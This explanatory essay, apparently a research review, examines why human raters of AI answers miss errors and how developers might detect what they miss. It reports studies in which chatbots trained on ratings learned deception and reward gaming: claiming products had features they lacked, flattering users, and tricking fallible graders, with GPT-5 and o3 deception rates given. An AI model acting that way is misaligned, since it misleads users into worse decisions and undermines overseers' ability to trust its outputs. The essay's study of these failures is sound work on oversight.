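The ChatGPT figure for lists comes from comparing two ChatGPT answers to the same request, so the copy had become almost as similar to ChatGPT in its use of lists as two ChatGPT answers were to each other.

In one example, both models explained why one machine learning method improves on another. Both answers began with an overview, listed several differences and ended with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly right and the copy's was completely wrong. A reader who didn't know the subject would struggle to tell them apart by their presentation.

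Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in confident, well-structured answers. That is plausible, but the workers compared answers to everyday requests, while the factual scores come from a different set of questions. Nobody counted the errors in the answers the workers saw. The copies also followed instructions much better than the original models did, which is a good reason to rate them highly. The 70% figure also includes ties.

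More examples made the copies' style more like ChatGPT's but didn't improve their general knowledge, and their ratings soon stopped rising. But when the researchers trained a model on thousands of short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its score on such questions rose from 20% to 27%. Starting with a larger model also helped. A rating based mainly on style would miss much of the difference between improvements in style and improvements in knowledge.

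### A shop assistant that oversells

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case where raters can't check an answer when they rate it. A chatbot helps a customer choose between three products. The chatbot has a table of their features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, but the customer can see at most the prices. The customer rates the chatbot before finding out whether the product is suitable.

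A language model played the customer and chose which of two conversations was better. As the chatbot trained on these immediate choices, satisfaction rose but the value of the purchases fell. The chatbot learned, for instance, to say that products had 8K resolution when none did.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature and up to 1, depending on the price, if the product had it. Buying nothing scored 0. The other chatbot in this table had learned from choices the simulated customer made after seeing what the product was like.

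| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they learned the outcome, although one had led them to much worse decisions. Its false claims were as readable as the other chatbot's true ones, and nothing in the conversation showed that they were false.

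In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at what one of these models told customers about whether the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the chatbot's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

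The model still seems to have the information. The probabilities it gave on multiple-choice questions about the products still reflected the facts fairly well, but its statements to customers depended much less on those probabilities than before.

The researchers also had a language model label misleading passages in the answers and compared the labels with the value of the customers' decisions. Empty, flowery language became more common after training but had no clear effect on decisions. Statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, did the most harm. They were associated with a drop of 0.89 in the value of a decision after training, compared with 0.49 before. This again suggests that customers' mistakes came more from what the chatbot told them or left out than from its attractive prose.

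This evidence comes from simulated customers rather than human raters, and the models had only seven or eight billion parameters. Evidence from widely used products is less controlled. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it extremely flattering. When a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful" instead of questioning it. Here the model won approval by agreeing with people, which many users could see for themselves, unlike a false product description.

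Research on political persuasion suggests that training can also make larger models more convincing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 19 models and 76,977 people in which later training and prompting increased persuasiveness far more than model size did. Some of that training specifically targeted persuasion, and changing a political opinion differs from getting a false statement past a rater. Still, the result makes it less likely that the effects in small models will disappear in larger ones.

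## What a rating measures when the rater cannot check

The customers in Liang and colleagues' study gave two chatbots almost the same rating until they learned that one had misled them. When people can't check an answer, or don't, their rating has to depend on something other than whether it is right. A simple model, not fitted to any data, illustrates roughly how much an error then lowers the rating.

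### Polish minus a penalty

Suppose an answer earns points for polish and loses c points whenever the rater believes it contains an error. The rater believes this about a share h of wrong answers (the catch rate) and a share f of right answers (the false alarm rate). The average ratings are then:

Right answer: polish − c × f

Wrong answer: polish − c × h

If two answers are equally polished but one contains an error, that one scores c(h − f) points lower on average. Suppose c is 3 points, and Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan, the imaginary raters from the start, each rate a correct but plain answer that gets 4 points for polish and a wrong but polished answer that gets 5.

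| Rater | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Average cost of an error | Plain, correct answer | Polished, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 10% | 1.80 | 3.70 | 2.90 |
| Ben | 37.5% | 1.7% | 1.08 | 3.95 | 3.88 |
| Chloe | 37.5% | 30% | 0.23 | 3.10 | 3.88 |
| Dan | 5% | 5% | 0 | 3.85 | 4.85 |

Ana clearly prefers the correct answer, and Ben barely does. Chloe catches as many errors as Ben, but she also suspects so many right answers that an error lowers her rating by only 0.23 points, far less than the one point she adds for polish. Dan's suspicions are unrelated to whether an answer is correct, so his ratings depend only on polish. Averaging thousands of ratings from people like Dan would reduce the noise, but the result would only measure very precisely how much they like polish.

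An error can also lower a rating only slightly because c is small, as when a rater notices a mistake but doesn't much mind it. Asking raters about accuracy separately, as Wu and Aji did, can help in that case, but not with errors the rater never noticed.

So far, polish has only added a bonus to the score. Now suppose it also hides errors, so that Ana's catch rate falls from 70% to 30% when the text is polished, while her false alarm rate stays at 10%. She now gives the polished, wrong answer 5 − 3 × 0.3 = 4.1 points and prefers it to the correct one. Polish has raised the wrong answer's score by 2.2 points, 1 from the bonus and 1.2 from hiding errors. A developer could correct for the bonus by taking a point off every polished answer. The correct answer would then lead again, but by 0.6 points, compared with 1.8 if polish didn't hide errors.

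### When polish is a fair clue

Rewarding polish can be reasonable, because a garbled explanation of a correct fact may be of little use to readers. Good organisation can also make errors easier to find. The precise descriptions in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task helped people reject wrong moves, and the tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' study were hard to check partly because they were badly organised. In the model, polish that makes errors easier to find raises h.

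Polish can be evidence of accuracy. Suppose 70% of polished answers are right but only 50% of plain ones. If a rater sees one of each and knows that exactly one is right, picking the polished one will be correct 70% of the time. A rater who judges only by polish would then give correct answers higher scores on average, even without being able to recognise a single error.

People seem to use the quality of an answer as a clue to whether it is true. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the participants who had come across false statements by a chatbot described poor content quality as the main sign that the statements were false. But "poor quality" included answers that were inconsistent or plainly wrong. People can also report only the false statements they noticed, so any that polished prose hid from them would be missing from their accounts.

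Polish is most useful as a clue to accuracy when some answers come from weak models that write badly and also get facts wrong. It is much less useful for comparing two answers from the same strong model, since both will be well written. Training on ratings makes polish an even weaker clue, because a model rewarded for polish will learn to polish its wrong answers too.

### Adding more raters

Developers often collect several ratings of the same answer. Suppose five raters work independently, and each catches 20% of errors, about the rate Cecil and Freedman found for medical answers. All five would miss an error 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so at least one would catch it 67% of the time, but a majority would catch it only 6% of the time.

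The table below applies these rates to 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, assuming that each rater also marks 5% of the right answers as wrong.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's verdict | 20 | 45 | 875 |
| At least one of five flags it | 67 | 204 | 763 |
| At least three of five flag it | 6 | 1 | 905 |

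The majority vote gives the most correct verdicts but catches the fewest errors. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine decisions, majority voting works only if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. These raters are right 87.5% of the time overall but only 20% on wrong answers, so a vote makes them better at approving right answers and worse at catching wrong ones.

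Majority votes can still raise accuracy in practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while the most common verdict among the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. As the table shows, though, a group can be more accurate overall without catching more errors.

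Counting any single flag catches far more errors, but only about a quarter of the flagged answers are wrong. That may be acceptable if someone then looks at each flagged answer more closely, as Cecil and Freedman's reviewers did.

All of this assumes the raters are independent. Suppose half of the errors fool everyone, and each rater catches 40% of the rest. The average catch rate is still 20%, but five raters between them now catch only 46% of the errors, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 50%. A majority of the five catches 16%, more than before, because the raters tend to catch the same errors.

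*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n correlated ones is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between raters. If γ is 0.1, five raters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten.

Different AI models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. The majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

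A developer can also give some raters' flags more weight than others'. A flag from Ben is right 15 times out of 16, while one from Chloe is right 15 times out of 33. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each rater's error rates for each kind of item from patterns of agreement across many items. In a simulation with three raters per item, where raters made more errors on one kind of item than on the other, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that this method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. But the method uses only the raters' verdicts, so it can't find errors that all of them overlook.

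### Estimating how many errors raters missed

Software testers have long faced a similar problem, since they know how many bugs they have found but not how many remain. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM described a way to estimate this, which Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, explains. One member of the team secretly plants errors in a program, and the others look for as many errors as they can. If they find the same share of planted and natural errors, then

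N = S × n / s

where S is the number of planted errors, s is the number of planted errors found, n is the number of natural errors found, and N is the estimated total of natural errors.

The same method, called error seeding, could estimate how many errors raters of model output miss. If a researcher plants 50 false statements in a batch of answers and the raters find 20 of them, their catch rate for planted errors is 40%. If they also find 30 natural errors, the batch contains an estimated 50 × 30 / 20 = 75 natural errors, of which they missed 45.

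The estimate depends on planted and natural errors being equally hard to find. If the raters caught only 20% of the natural errors, the 30 they found come from a total of 150, and they missed 120. If they caught 60%, the total was 50, and they missed 20. Pfleeger points out that nobody knows what the natural errors are like before finding them. Records from similar past projects can help, but projects that look similar may differ in their errors.

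*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, using 17 programs that different people had written for the same task. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both kinds of error varied enormously in difficulty, but overall they were about equally hard to find. Errors of the same type weren't equally hard, so planting the same types of errors that occur naturally isn't enough to match their difficulty. Occasionally, a planted error corrected a natural one.

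Planted errors may well differ from the errors AI systems make on their own. To test a system that decides whether to show a database answer, Venkat and Anjali planted errors in correct answers and looked at whether each check caught the kind it was built for. But they note that the model rarely invents a number and more often picks the wrong column or definition, which a check for missing tables or unsupported numbers won't catch. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) likewise argues that false statements induced by researchers inevitably differ from those that arise in real use.

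Pfleeger describes an alternative that needs no planted errors. Two groups search the same program independently. If one finds 25 errors, the other finds 30, and 15 are on both lists, the first group found half of what the second found. If it also found half of all the errors, there are 50 in total. The two groups have found 40 different errors between them, so about ten remain.

But this method also can't detect errors that all raters miss. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors, of which 50 are missed by everyone, and each of two groups finds 40% of the other 50. Each group finds 20, with about eight in common, so the estimate is 20 × 20 / 8 = 50, half the true number. Planted errors can reveal that raters miss a certain kind of error, but only if whoever plants them thinks to include that kind.

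Planted errors can also help keep people attentive. Air-defence systems showed radar operators artificial aircraft because the operators became less alert when real targets were very rare. Raters who check a reliable model are in a similar position because the model rarely makes errors.

### Raters who could check but don't

Some raters have the time, sources and knowledge to check an answer but don't. In September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarised an investigation by the news site 404 Media into the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three OpenAI contractors who spoke to 404 Media said people had lost the work for using AI to do it. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing at random without paying attention,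 or picking the worst answer on purpose. These accounts are anonymous, so they can't establish how common such behaviour is.

A contractor who chooses at random has equal catch and false alarm rates, as Dan does. Random ratings add noise but don't favour polished answers. A rater who skims and picks whichever answer looks better does more damage, because those choices all favour polished answers.

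Better incentives could reduce raters' mistakes, though the bonus in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment reduced errors by only about a sixth. Rewarding correct verdicts also requires knowing which verdicts are correct, and planted errors make that possible for part of the work. Rewarding raters for agreeing with one another is easier but could backfire. If each rater catches only 20% of errors, someone who flags a real error will usually disagree with the rest of the group and lose the reward.

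### Too little time, or nothing to check against

Other raters want to check but lack the time. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a *Guardian* article based on interviews with people who rate Gemini's answers. One rater said her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes around two minutes, so if the answer made ten claims worth checking, she would have had less than 80 seconds for each. Kabir and colleagues, by comparison, needed 25 minutes to check one programming answer properly.

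Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, published in October 2026, describes a communications specialist who rated output for a leading AI company through an agency. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when workers went over it, so raters who ran over the limit to check a fact lost money.

Developers don't always ask raters for a thorough check. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports on guidelines for rating Bard, the chatbot that came before Gemini. Raters sometimes had as little as three minutes, and the guidelines told them to grade some answers from what they knew or a quick web search: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

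If giving raters more time is too expensive, a developer can speed up checking by showing the evidence beside the text. Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) built GENAUDIT, a tool that does this for summaries and other texts based on a document. When the reader moves to a sentence in the summary, the tool highlights the document sentences that support it. It also marks words that the document doesn't support and suggests corrections.

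In a test of the tool, four people had three minutes per summary to find errors that GPT-3.5 had planted in summaries of BBC news articles. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it, on 48 summaries each.

These four were the best of 23 applicants in a qualifying test, so the results may not apply to ordinary raters. The tool gave them suggested corrections as well as evidence, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The benefit may also be smaller for natural errors. In a separate test on summaries by eight models, where about 4% of the words were wrong, the tool marked only 40% of the wrong words, though 95% of its marks were correct. A more sensitive setting marked 60% of the wrong words, but only 40% of its marks were correct.

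Jain and colleagues tested the effects of evidence and advice separately. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict, and they showed different parts of its output to different raters. They focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure. On these sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw only the search results and quotations.

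Showing raters only the evidence worked well because it rarely misled them. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was correct, the evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were even more accurate when the verdict was right (84% to 86%), but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

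But the benefit didn't last. Raters from the same pool improved with practice, and in a later round, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of the full set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. By then the evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help. This suggests training raters may sometimes help more than giving them a tool.

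### Too little knowledge

Time and sources don't help raters much if they can't understand the sources. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reported that Google had stopped letting contractors skip answers they lacked the expertise to rate. Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that individual ratings don't directly affect its algorithms.

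That reply is reasonable if the developer keeps the note and treats the rating as a judgement of style. If the developer combines all the ratings into one score, a non-specialist's opinion of the formatting of a medical answer will count the same way as a doctor's opinion of its content.

AI companies usually respond by hiring specialists. According to Bianet, agencies now supply them with programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists, and one of the largest says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. But qualifications don't guarantee careful checking. The medical professionals in Cecil and Freedman's first pass caught few of the errors, as did the students and AI researchers.

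Specialists can share their knowledge with other raters by writing a detailed rubric, a list of specific things an answer should or shouldn't contain. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor might write that the answer must give the temperature at which to seek help and must not recommend aspirin. A rater without medical training, or a model, can then check each item. This replaces a broad question about quality with narrow ones, as in the tasks where Kamoi and colleagues' experts caught nearly every error. But a rubric covers only the errors its writer anticipated, so it won't help a rater notice an invented clinic in an answer that satisfies every item.

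### Replacing or supplementing the rater

Developers don't need raters to judge correctness when a computer can check the answer. It can run a program against tests or use a proof checker to verify each step of a proof. The tests have to be thorough, though. In Wen and colleagues' study, a model trained with two easy tests mostly learned to pass easy tests.

Developers increasingly use AI graders to check ordinary factual answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a model with web access that looked for errors in answers to typical ChatGPT requests. People who independently judged the claims it extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This fits the medical study, where GPT-5 caught far more errors than individual annotators. But people judged only the claims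 the grader had extracted, so the comparison doesn't measure errors in the claims it left out.

AI graders make mistakes too, and OpenAI warns in the same document that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because success earns a high reward. One of its countermeasures resembles error seeding. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it had made impossible, for example by disabling a tool, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. The developer knows the right response to such a task from the start, so no rater has to work it out.

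When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. In programming tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, the rates were 17% for GPT-5 and 47% for o3. These improvements don't show how honest GPT-5 is on tasks where failure is harder to recognise.

Google DeepMind has explored dividing the work between people and AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) proposed giving raters AI assistance and combining their labels with those of AI raters. It also warned that people might always defer to a persuasive explanation. Later that year, Jain and colleagues tested a way of combining human and AI verdicts. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and measured confidence by the share of runs that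 agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used people's verdicts instead.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain sentences with evidence | 91.3% |

People improved the result because they did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, scoring 71.3% compared with 60.5%. The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because no person sees the sentences it is confident about. The correct labels also came from human raters, though more careful ones, so the figures would not include errors that fooled everyone.

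### When nobody has a gold label

Sometimes even a careful check doesn't settle whether an answer is right. Cecil and Freedman sent some of their medical sections to two doctors or two fact-checkers. The two doctors agreed 81% of the time, and the two fact-checkers 67%. In 12% of their initial judgements, doctors said they needed to do more research. Some of the disagreements between reviewers probably come from slips, but others concern how much an omission matters or how strong the evidence has to be.

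A developer without a verified correct answer can ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Venkat and Anjali compared their system's original confidence score with one based mainly on agreement among five answers. On a new set of questions, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 72.5% of the time with the new score, up from 56.6%, counting ties as half. The system also withheld 8.8% of right answers, down from 49.0%.

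But five answers from one model can all contain the same error, just as five raters can all miss it. If a company uses "last year" to mean its financial year and hasn't recorded this anywhere, the model may assume the calendar year every time. Its answers will then agree and all be wrong. Only a reviewer who already knows the company's definition can catch the error.

A person's judgement is also the only direct evidence of what that person wants. Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. A model may predict which of two condolence letters a widow would rather receive, but she decides whether the prediction was right.

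A rater may still prefer a letter because of something false in it, such as an invented kind remark about her husband. Many requests raise some questions that the rater can settle and others that she can't. A tenant who asks for a letter to a landlord can judge whether the tone is right but may not know whether the law it cites exists. If the developer asks the tenant for a single score, a letter with the right tone can score well even if the law is invented.
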